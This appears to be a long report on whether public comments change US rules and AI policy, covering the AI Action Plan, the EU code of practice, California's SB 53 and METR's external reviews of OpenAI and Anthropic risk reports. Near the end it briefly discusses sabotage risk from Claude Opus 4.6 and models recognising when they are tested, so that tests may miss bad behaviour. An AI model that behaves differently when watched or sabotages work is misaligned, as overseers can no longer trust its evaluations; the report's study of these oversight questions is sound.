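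Shapiro reports that agencies agreed with commenters on 42% of issues overall. They made no change on 9% of those issues, because the draft rule already dealt with the concern or the law prevented a change. The share that led to changes was therefore closer to 38%, though Shapiro sometimes gives it as 42%.

Even that may overstate how responsive agencies are to comments. Shapiro took his list of issues from the preambles, where each agency decides how to group and describe the comments it received, so an objection that the agency left out isn't counted as a failure. He also studied only finished rules, which matters most for the legal arguments. If an agency accepts that it has no authority to issue a rule, it will usually withdraw the rule, and the commenter's complete success won't be in his sample.

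The table shows that agencies agreed to 38% of requests for substantive changes, which seems inconsistent with a former EPA general counsel's view that the process is "Kabuki theater". But Shapiro's figures don't show how large those changes were, and an agency may look for requests it can grant without changing the core of its rule.

### Mass campaigns and members of Congress

An earlier study of 22 EPA rules found that the agency cited form letters from mass campaigns less often than detailed comments, and that its changes to the rules matched the form letters less closely. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord objects that this comparison treats two parts of the same campaign as if they were competing. The Sierra Club's lawyers send a technical comment and its digital team collects signatures to get the same result. A better test would be whether the lawyers are more successful when signatures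 support their comment.

To test this, he grouped commenters into coalitions. He took a random sample of 31 proposed rules that had attracted a mass campaign, and 45 others on which the same organisations had commented without a mass campaign. Coders compared what each coalition wanted with how the rule changed between draft and final version. They scored the result from −2 (the rule moved firmly away from what the coalition wanted) to 2 (the coalition got most of what it asked for).

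He found little evidence that campaigns directly help. In one of his examples, 15 environmental groups generated about 944,000 comments on a proposal by the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers to extend clean water protections. The final rule kept the protections they wanted and added some others, but not all they had requested, so the coalition scored 1. In another, on an earlier rule about fine air pollution, a coalition of three environmental groups also scored 1 without running a campaign, even though most commenters opposed them.

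Groups choose when to run campaigns, just as amici choose when to file, so campaigns may have an effect even if none is visible. If groups save mass campaigns for the hardest fights, they will often lose even when the campaigns help. Judge-Lord also gave priority to changes in the text of rules, so he may have missed campaigns that mainly delayed a rule or kept the agency from dropping it. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission told him that thousands of supportive comments on its "Do Not Call" rule had deterred members of Congress whom the telemarketing industry was counting on to kill the rule.

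Fan and Yao's EPA data also suggest that officials don't follow the majority of commenters. If they did, opposition should have led to more revision than support did. The agency revised 62% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68% of those that at least one supported, but the difference was not statistically significant, and some obligations fell into both groups.

Campaigns may have more effect through Congress. Judge-Lord found that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups had mobilised the public, and that coalitions did better when more legislators backed them. But public interest groups ran most of the campaigns, and legislators disproportionately sided with business-led coalitions.

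In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) counted how often the SEC cited each of 451 comments that members of Congress sent on its proposals from 2010 onwards in the final rules. Committee chairs and members of the majority party, who have more power to hurt the agency, were cited no more often than their colleagues. Longer comments were cited more often, which Kinnard takes as evidence that the SEC was responding to quality.

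Length is a doubtful measure of quality, because a 20-page comment can raise 20 points and be cited for each, while a two-page comment, the median in his data, can't. The finding about power is more convincing, because the SEC could easily cite a committee chair's comment if it wanted to please the chair. This finding also doesn't contradict Judge-Lord, who looked at how many politicians supported a coalition and whether it won. Broad support in Congress could influence an agency even if a committee chair's position doesn't. An agency could also give in to a powerful member after a phone call and never cite the member's comment.

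### Cited, answered and refused

Kinnard's measure raises the question of whether a citation shows any influence at all. The best evidence is Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory, 2026), a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. Love separated each rule's binding provisions from its preamble, and used software that compares the meaning of passages to track how the provisions had changed. This let him see whether an agency that cited a comment had also made a change that responded to it.

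In roughly two-thirds of cases, the comment hadn't changed the rule, and the comments that agencies cited and then rejected came particularly from well-resourced groups. Love concludes that an agency can give commenters a hearing as a substitute for acting on what they say.

If agencies are building a record for court, as Love argues, they can show that they considered an objection by writing a few paragraphs, which is much easier than changing the rule. They have most reason to write these replies to groups that can afford to sue, which would explain why they cite those groups so often but change so little in response. Shapiro's data fit this account. Agencies accepted only 14% of arguments about their legal authority, but when they rejected one, they spent an average of 552 words on it, compared with 207 for other issues. A few very long replies produced that difference, as one would expect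 if agencies' lawyers concentrate on the objections most likely to reach a judge.

Agencies also add explanation more readily than they change requirements. In *The Climate Movement's Impact on Technocratic Policymaking*, Judge-Lord (2021) describes a 2013 EPA proposal on air pollution in the Navajo Nation that attracted 421 comments, some about climate change and its unequal effects. The final version had nine new paragraphs on environmental justice and a brief statement that climate change belonged under other laws. Across about 20,000 policy documents, he found that agencies were more likely to address climate concerns in a final rule when commenters had raised them, though addressing a concern can mean only discussing it. In *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, he found that community groups and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely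 to get the policies they asked for.

The two-thirds figure doesn't show that agencies are unwilling to change their rules. The law requires them to answer significant objections whether or not they agree, so an official who read every comment fairly and found most of them wrong would leave the same record as one who never meant to change anything. Some citations without a change may be successes for commenters who supported the proposal. When the SEC proposed new disclosure rules for companies that buy back their shares, Senators Marco Rubio and Tammy Baldwin wrote in support. Kinnard notes that the SEC cited their comment and kept the requirements largely as they were. If Love's count includes citations like this one, it overstates how often agencies turned people down.

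It is also unclear how far fear of litigation explains what commenters write. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin read comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that the vast majority only supplied information. Very few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. They see this as a problem for the idea that commenting is bargaining backed by threats. But an agency's lawyers can expect a lawsuit after reading a bank's detailed legal comment, even if the comment doesn't mention one, so the rarity of open threats is little evidence of how agencies read the other comments.

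### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers defining success differently. Suppose an agency proposes a pollution limit that factories must meet within two years. A trade association asks for four years and gets three. A state government asks the agency to define a term, and it does. Environmental groups ask for a stricter limit, and the agency refuses in a careful reply that cites them ten times. Another 50,000 people write in to support the original limit, and the agency keeps it.

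These methods would give different but accurate findings about the same rule. By Shapiro's method, the agency agreed with commenters on most of the issues they raised. A researcher counting citations, as Kinnard did, would conclude that the environmental groups had the most influence, while Love's method would show ten citations with no change. The Yackees would find that the rule had moved towards business. Someone looking for the effect of the 50,000 letters would find no change in the limit, and couldn't tell whether the agency would have weakened it without them.

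The studies also covered different kinds of rules, so the results of one may not hold for the other. The Yackees looked at low-profile rules, where a business may be the only party paying attention. Judge-Lord's sample contains many bitter public disputes, in which each side has organised support and one side's gain is often the other's loss.

Sample size also involves a trade-off. With 11 rules, Golden could read the documents and interview officials, but one unusual rule could change her conclusions. One rule would matter little among Love's 854, but no one could read them all closely, so he had to use software to identify changes made in response to comments. When Fan and Yao checked similar software by hand, they found it was badly wrong about which edits changed what a firm must do. Love's program may be more accurate, but similar errors could make his figure too high or too low. His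 large sample makes it very likely that citation and change often don't occur together, but the exact share is less certain.

Fan and Yao's results illustrate how hard it is to say who benefits. Among the heavily discussed EPA obligations that they checked by hand, organisations were most of the commenters on 87% of those with only editorial changes, but on 57% of those with substantive changes. They found this pattern when comparing different rulemakings but couldn't establish it within the same one, so it may arise because organisations comment more on the kinds of rule that agencies tend to edit lightly, rather than because they win only minor edits. Fan and Yao also had to guess from the comments' titles which commenters were organisations.

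### Influence before the draft

Nearly all of these studies compare the draft with the final rule, so they miss anything that happened before the draft appeared. A firm that had already persuaded officials by then may send no comment, or a short one in support, and these studies would record it as having no influence. This could help explain why Golden found so little business dominance.

Access at this stage is extremely unequal. In the 90 EPA rules that Wagner and colleagues studied, industry averaged 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule before the EPA published a proposal, while public interest groups averaged 0.7. More contact doesn't necessarily mean more influence, and the EPA needs technical facts that only the factories have. Even so, a public interest group that first sees a rule when it is published has missed extensive discussions between industry and the agency.

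Some evidence suggests that firms benefit from meeting officials before a rule is released. Kinnard describes research on firms that both commented on Federal Reserve rules and met Fed officials before the rules came out. The firms' shares made unusual gains, worth tens of billions of dollars, when the rules were released, so investors apparently thought the firms had done well. The gains were associated mostly with the meetings and hardly at all with the comments. But firms with the most at stake are also the most likely to get a meeting, so the meetings may not have caused all of the gains.

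West concluded that comments have limited use because they arrive late. By the time an agency publishes a draft, its staff have chosen an approach and senior officials have approved it. The agency can still clarify a definition or extend a deadline, but a commenter who wants a different approach is asking it to abandon months of work. Agencies may also limit the influence of comments on purpose. Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* discusses research by Rachel Augustine Potter, who found that agencies under pressure from interest groups strategically write complicated proposals and keep the rulemaking period short.

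Agencies sometimes change a rule after issuing the final version. The EPA did this to about 70% of the rules in Wagner and colleagues' study, usually because someone had asked it to reconsider or sued. The gap between industry and public interest groups was much smaller at this stage than in the comments.

Outsiders therefore face a tradeoff over when to comment. Officials are most free to change course before a draft exists, but at that stage they can ignore what they are told and don't have to disclose who else has spoken to them. Once the draft is out, they must answer significant objections, but they have much less reason to rethink the policy. A request for information lets people who can't get a meeting comment early. Anyone who answers one should still send the argument again when the draft appears, because officials only have to respond to comments that arrive during the official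 comment period.

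## What became of public comments on AI policy?

The best-studied US consultation on AI policy was a request for information, so officials had no duty to respond to comments. On 6 February 2025 the White House asked what should go into its AI Action Plan, a statement of the administration's priorities. It received 10,068 comments by the deadline of 15 March, published them in April and released the plan on 23 July.

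### What commenters asked for and what they got

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort the comments by sender and outlook. They counted 16 comments from the largest technology firms, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". They discarded another 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Their "civil society" group includes trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase as well as artists, universities and civil rights groups, so its totals are a poor guide to what campaigners think. Canada's government has since used similar tools to summarise its own AI consultation, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*.

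Their close reading of 45 comments is more informative. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Companies widely supported public investment in energy, computing and training, but disagreed about much else. Meta opposed export controls on open models, which anyone can download. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some models, and thought developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Civil rights groups asked for bias audits and legal remedies for people harmed by AI systems. The EFF wanted the public to be able to comment before government agencies buy AI tools.

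Carvão and colleagues finished their paper a month before the plan came out, so it can't show who got what they asked for. In an analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan compared the plan with the roughly 755 comments from organisations. The table combines the findings of this comparison with the requests Carvão and colleagues describe.

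| Subject | What commenters wanted | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Many organisations wanted AI education in schools or retraining for workers | Support for both, building on two earlier executive orders |
| Energy and data centres | Many wanted a larger and more reliable electricity grid | Support for this, plus faster permits and weaker environmental rules |
| Federal framework for managing AI risks | Many wanted to keep or expand it | A revision to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
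| State AI laws | Big technology companies and investors wanted federal law to override them | An instruction to consider limiting AI funding for states with obstructive rules |
| "Woke AI" | Few organisations made it a priority | A top priority |
| Copyright | Nearly all individuals and many organisations were worried about it | Nothing |
| Privacy | Many wanted a national privacy law | No new protections |
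| High-risk uses of AI | Many wanted limits that depend on the level of risk | No limits, but support for testing and research |

The most common concern had no effect. More than 9,000 individuals commented, and nearly all objected to how AI companies use copyrighted work to train their models. Some of this opposition was probably organised. Tran and colleagues reproduce two near-identical comments from federal AI consultations, one by an artist and one by the owner of a small animation business, that accuse OpenAI and Google of demanding special exceptions to copyright law. Officials must have known about the issue, because in the speech that launched the plan, President Trump argued against enforcing copyright so strictly that it holds back innovation. They may well have understood the commenters and disagreed with them.

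Other requests were beyond the White House's power to grant. Only Congress can pass a national privacy law, and the plan doesn't propose legislation.

The plan has no legal force, so a request that got into it did not necessarily change what anyone has to do. Trump issued three executive orders alongside it that do bind federal agencies. One speeds up permits for data centres, as many commenters had wanted. Another promotes exports of American AI technology. The third concerns "woke AI", which few of the organisations had raised. If the consultation changed a binding decision, it was most likely the order on data centres, though the administration already regarded energy supply as essential to winning the AI race.

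### Why a match doesn't show influence

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the main topics of the comments with those of the plan. It concluded that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and that individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives are less well represented.

The analysis used topic modelling, which looks for words that tend to occur together, such as "grid", "energy" and "power". This can show that a company and the White House wrote about the same subject, but not that they agreed about it. For example, many organisations asked the government to keep or expand the federal risk framework. Topic modelling would find a match because the plan also discusses the framework, but it does so partly in order to cut material that some of the framework's supporters may have valued.

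Agreement between the White House's AI plan and a comment doesn't show that the comment had influence, because the White House had chosen its direction before it asked for comments. An executive order of 23 January had made American dominance in AI the goal. According to NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, the plan was also meant to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private companies. A company that asked for light regulation was agreeing with a decision already made, while a civil rights group that asked for compulsory audits wanted officials to reverse it. The plan would probably have been closer to the companies' views even if nobody had read the comments. Companies may have helped form those views in earlier private conversations, which the comments don't record.

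The result also depends on which comments a researcher reads. Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan list the plan's approach to state AI laws among the ideas that departed from the main themes of the 755 comments. Someone who read only the letters from OpenAI, Google and Meta would count it as a partial success for those companies. Before the plan came out, the White House had backed a failed attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, so officials had several possible sources for the idea.

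A shared specific proposal is better evidence that a comment influenced the plan than a shared topic is. The venture capital firm True Ventures suggested an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center" to pool intelligence about cyber threats, and the plan calls for a centre with the same name. Officials may have taken the idea from the firm's comment. But banks, hospitals and other industries have had such centres for years, so another commenter or an official could easily have thought of one for AI.

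Researchers can trace the influence of comments more closely when an agency publishes a draft. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset that links 42.3 million comments to federal rules, shows that when agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording 11–26% of the time. The White House did not publish a draft of the Action Plan, so outsiders cannot tell which passages it rewrote after reading the comments.

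### What evidence did commenters supply?

Comments may give officials useful information even if nobody can trace their effect. Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that commenters cited on AI policy. They found 208 notices about AI in the government's official journal. From these they kept 40 dockets (the public files of proposed rules or requests for information) from ten agencies. Each docket was closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

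The 40 dockets contained 13,698 comments, most of which probably came from the Action Plan consultation. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, about 80% of them from individuals. They also removed near-duplicates, files without readable text, and attached reports or news articles. This left 2,664 comments. Businesses wrote 709 of them, more than any other group.

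A language model then found the sources each comment cited. On comments the researchers had marked up by hand, it found 81–90% of the citations, and 80–82% of the citations it reported were correct. The researchers estimated how the number of citations varied with commenter type, holding comment length constant and allowing for differences between organisations and between dockets. The last column of the table applies their ratios to a comment of typical length.

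| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | 95% interval | Sources in a typical comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 1.7–3.3 | 10 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times | 1.8–3.0 | 9 |
| Government body | 2.2 times | 1.3–3.6 | 9 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 1.3–2.1 | 7 |
| Business | 1 | – | 4 |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.5–0.8 | 2 or 3 |

The differences among the first four groups could be due to chance, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did. Businesses also relied mostly on websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blog posts. In comments of equal length, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources. The difference in legal sources suggests that companies may describe their own experience and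 leave the legal argument to their associations.

More than half of the commenters (56% of 779) cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 commenters (5% of the total) made 55% of these citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, as earlier research had found in the food industry, but they found no reliable difference between types of commenter.

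Part of their discussion seems to contradict this, because it describes businesses as the group that most often cites its own research. In their figures for research articles, 40% of the works universities cited were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it consisted of preprints, compared with 39% for universities. Preprints are papers posted before other scientists have reviewed them for a journal or conference.

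Preprints made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 (44%) later passed peer review, so an official who reads these comments can't assume that reviewers have checked the research in them. The other preprints weren't necessarily bad, since some were too recent to have been through peer review and AI researchers often rely on preprints. After accounting for differences between organisations, the researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how much they relied on preprints.

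Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for fears of information capture. They have good evidence against one version of that fear, in which companies overwhelm officials with citations that nobody else can match. Companies usually cite fewer sources than their critics do in comments of the same length.

Wagner's original worry was about volume, which the study removes from the comparison by holding length constant. By the study's figures, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. A business could therefore cite as many sources as a university by writing twice as much, and officials would have more to read. The study also excluded attached reports, which can easily bury an agency in technical detail. Only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, and many of the extra files were copies, so this exclusion probably affects the totals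 less than the adjustment for length.

Counting citations also misses claims made without a source. The most valuable thing an AI company can tell a regulator may be something only the company knows, such as how often its safeguards fail, and it may cite nothing when it does. Whether that information is useful or misleading, the study would record it as a lack of evidence. The study also doesn't account for who funded the research. It counts a university paper funded by an AI company as university work, even when that company is the one citing it.

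Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has big advantages elsewhere, including in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also don't know how the citations affected officials. Their results are most useful for assessing how informative comments are, and suggest that an agency that kept only industry's submissions would lose most of the published research it could have received.

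### Australia, the United States and Colombia

Other governments have also asked for comments on AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in three countries that published the responses.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
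| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published submissions) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Government's next document | Interim response, January 2024 | Report to the White House, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 |

Colombia's science ministry made commenting difficult. It released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened, didn't attach it to the announcement, and first posted about the consultation on social media with five days left. One respondent complained of trouble finding the document. The ministry issued the final roadmap six days after the deadline, which was enough time to read the 73 comments but not to rethink the roadmap. It wrote that citizens had improved the document. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes made in response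 to comments. When they asked, the ministry replied that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the president, ran the US consultation. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Anonymous commenters strongly supported open models, and the agency's report advised against restricting these models for the time being. The report mentioned the request for comments but did not explain how they had affected its conclusions, so those commenters can't tell whether they influenced the advice.

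Australia did much better. Besides taking written submissions, its industry department held 11 roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. In its interim response, the government summarised the comments, said what it would do about them, and replied to particular submissions, including one from the software company Salesforce and one from an anonymous individual. After commenters called for specialised oversight, the government also set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards.

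Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless decline to call any of the three governments responsive, because they think none of them really changed policy as a result of the comments. That is fair to Colombia and the United States but seems harsh on Australia. Australia's government decided to set up an expert group, though it lasted only until September 2024, and explained how comments had contributed to that decision. But the department might have been planning such a group anyway, so its explanation doesn't prove that the comments influenced the decision.

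Their other main complaint is that far less than 1% of each country's population took part. Low turnout is a serious problem if a government claims to be measuring public opinion, though surveying a random sample would work better than attracting more volunteers. It matters less if the purpose is to find mistakes in a policy, because one well-informed person may be enough to spot them.

### Two processes with public drafts

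The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models shows more clearly what changed during a consultation. Companies can follow the voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The nearly 1,000 participants included AI companies, academics, campaign groups and copyright holders. Independent experts led the working groups and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final code in July 2025.

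Early drafts of the code would have required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The March draft made this optional. The final code names four risks that these developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. It also requires them to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other risks, which restored part of what campaigners had lost.

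Critics thought the companies had too much access. The Commission had arranged separate workshops where model developers could talk to the experts writing the code. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, called this privileged access and complained that other participants had far fewer chances to engage with those experts. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, had already withdrawn in protest at the March draft.

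The change to the section on discrimination fits the critics' account, but the experts may have had a legal reason for it. The AI Act defines the risks in question as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate. The drafts don't show whether the experts found this argument convincing or gave in to the companies.

Companies also had influence that didn't depend on meetings, because they were free not to sign and the code would have failed if most large developers had refused. That gave the experts a reason to avoid anything the companies couldn't accept, however many campaigners asked for it. The companies still didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

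California also published a draft for comment, and its process led to a law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group on how the state should regulate such models. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took comments until 8 April and issued the final version in June.

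The final report kept the draft's main recommendations: more openness from companies about safety, risk assessments by outsiders, a system for reporting dangerous incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers. It also noted that evidence of some risks, including AI helping people make biological and chemical weapons, had grown since March. That evidence could have prompted the additions even without the public comments.

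The report had a much clearer effect on legislation than the comments had on the report. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was already sponsoring a narrower bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and proposed a public computing service. In July 2025, a few weeks after the final report, he amended the bill to require large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and said he was drawing on the report. Newsom signed the bill in September and also credited the working group.

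The recommendation on outside assessment fared worst. Wiener's July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Under the law, large developers have to disclose how much they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to use any.

The working group may have contributed political support more than new ideas. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections. The governor had vetoed that bill, but he could more easily sign a milder version once experts he had chosen recommended many of the same measures. The report would still have been influential, since the measures might not have become law without it, but that influence would belong to the three invited experts and their colleagues. The public record gives much less reason to think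 that the people who commented on their draft changed anything.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

In 2026 the White House wrote a framework for voluntary government review of certain advanced AI models before their release. It showed the framework to selected companies but did not publish it. The administration finished the framework by 1 August, its internal deadline. Some details emerged after officials met large technology companies on 4 August (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

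More than 25 organisations signed a letter asking the White House to publish the framework, as *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported. The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the progressive group Public Citizen. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The signatories argue that secrecy could strengthen the largest companies, which can prepare for the review while their competitors have to guess its terms.

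This objection is weaker for developers of cheap open models if the framework exempts them. They would still want to know exactly where the exemption ends, which they can't find out without the text.

The administration could defend its secrecy by arguing that a detailed account of the tests could help hostile governments or criminals get around them, although The Next Web notes that it hadn't made this argument in public. That would justify withholding the tests themselves, but it is a much less convincing reason to hide how long a review takes, who carries it out or which models it covers.

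Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. It sued on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

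Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal, dated 30 October. Officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Because they had a legal duty to account for what they withheld, the lawsuit produced a list showing that the framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Their stated reasons for withholding it included the law's exemptions for classified information and internal government discussions. The letter from 25 organisations had not persuaded the White House to publish anything.

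On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a separate, voluntary accord, and Trump posted the text online the same day. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check them, and create board committees to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it.

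The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Because the accord is public, outsiders can check whether the companies keep to it. The review framework is not public, so outsiders can't check whether it is followed, and anyone who wants to suggest improvements has to guess what it contains.

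## Do outside experts change what AI companies decide?

The White House showed its review framework to almost no one but a few companies. AI companies also keep much of their safety evidence secret, but some now show it to chosen outsiders, who publish an opinion on it. Much of the public record of this practice comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities.

### How Anthropic's external review works

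Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a partly redacted risk report every three to six months. It calls external review of these reports an experiment and promises only to "work toward" making it routine. External review is required in two situations.

One situation arises when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps govern the company) can decide that a report leaves out that much. The other arises when the Trust asks for a review.

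A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research and is likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. For example, if a normal year's gains in computing power and efficiency are together equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

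Anthropic applies this test to itself and has reworded it twice since rewriting the whole policy in February 2026. The company doesn't need a reviewer if it publishes a nearly complete report on a highly capable model, which is reasonable because anyone can then criticise the report. It also doesn't need one for a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold, which is harder to defend.

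On 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers, along with a right to regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust can request a review of the whole report or of certain sections, but the review may be private. Apart from the company's managers and directors, only the Trust can force a review. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust did not use this power for the August 2026 risk report, and he thought it should do so next time.

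Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board. The reviewers must know how tests of AI models can mislead, and have reasons to be candid rather than please the company. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them in the organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works at Anthropic.

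Reviewers see every section of the report, though Anthropic can divide the sections among several organisations. It may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning, their disagreements and ways to reduce the risks. Reviewers also judge whether the redactions in the public version are justified and whether any redacted passage bears on a disagreement. They can't reveal confidential information, but they may publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

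Anthropic has no duty to answer outside reviewers, whereas a US agency must respond to significant comments. If a reviewer concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, Anthropic could keep using it without explanation and still comply with its policy.

The timetable also limits how much a review can affect a decision. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the risk report and any plans to release models, taking account of whatever outside feedback has arrived by then. They then send the report to the board and the Trust, and within a week Anthropic shares it with the external reviewers. A reviewer who uses the full 30 days could publish more than a month after the decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, but doesn't yet require it. It usually asks trusted outsiders for comments while drafting. As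 with US regulations, these early, informal contacts may matter more than the official stage, and the public can't see them.

### What reviews have changed

The effect of METR's review of OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b is unusually easy to assess because both organisations counted how many recommendations OpenAI adopted. OpenAI planned to let anyone download the model, so its researchers retrained it to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. They asked outsiders to check their methods, and METR (2025) sent 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's figures add up to eight. OpenAI also explained why it rejected the others, though no law required it to.

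Some of the changes were useful. OpenAI corrected a test of laboratory protocols that had overstated what models could do, and retested all the models on the corrected version. It also added training data closer to what the test measured, so that the retrained model would be more likely to show its full ability. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth.

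METR's sixth request, for clear criteria for when a model counts as highly dangerous, mattered most for the release decision. OpenAI replied that it uses a "holistic process". It later said it had set thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them. METR could therefore see how OpenAI measured the danger, but didn't know what result would have stopped the release.

OpenAI also considered only recommendations that its staff could carry out in 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations. That looks slightly better than the record of US agencies in Shapiro's study, which changed their rules on about 38% of the issues that commenters raised. But OpenAI had told METR beforehand which kinds of recommendation it would consider, which is help that most people who comment on a regulation don't get.

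Two later METR reviews give better evidence of influence than researchers usually have. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR sent a draft of its criticisms on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report six days later. METR (2026) then published two versions of its review, one for each version of the report, and listed the two significant and six minor objections it had dropped. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic hadn't explained clearly enough what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

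Most studies of public comments compare a draft with a final text and have to infer what prompted each change. METR put its objections to Anthropic's report in writing, and Anthropic then revised the report partly in response. Anthropic might have noticed some of the problems itself, but it is unlikely to have addressed so many of METR's objections within six days by coincidence.

The most serious objection remained after the revision. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and METR feared that this had caused Anthropic's tests to miss bad behaviour. METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of the sessions in which its staff used Claude to write code, up from 10%. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without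 a major incident. Because the review relied on evidence from after the release, it can't have influenced the decision to release the model.

The other review covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and it reported that none of them believed it could. But five had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had then contacted them to discuss it. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as evidence of safety.

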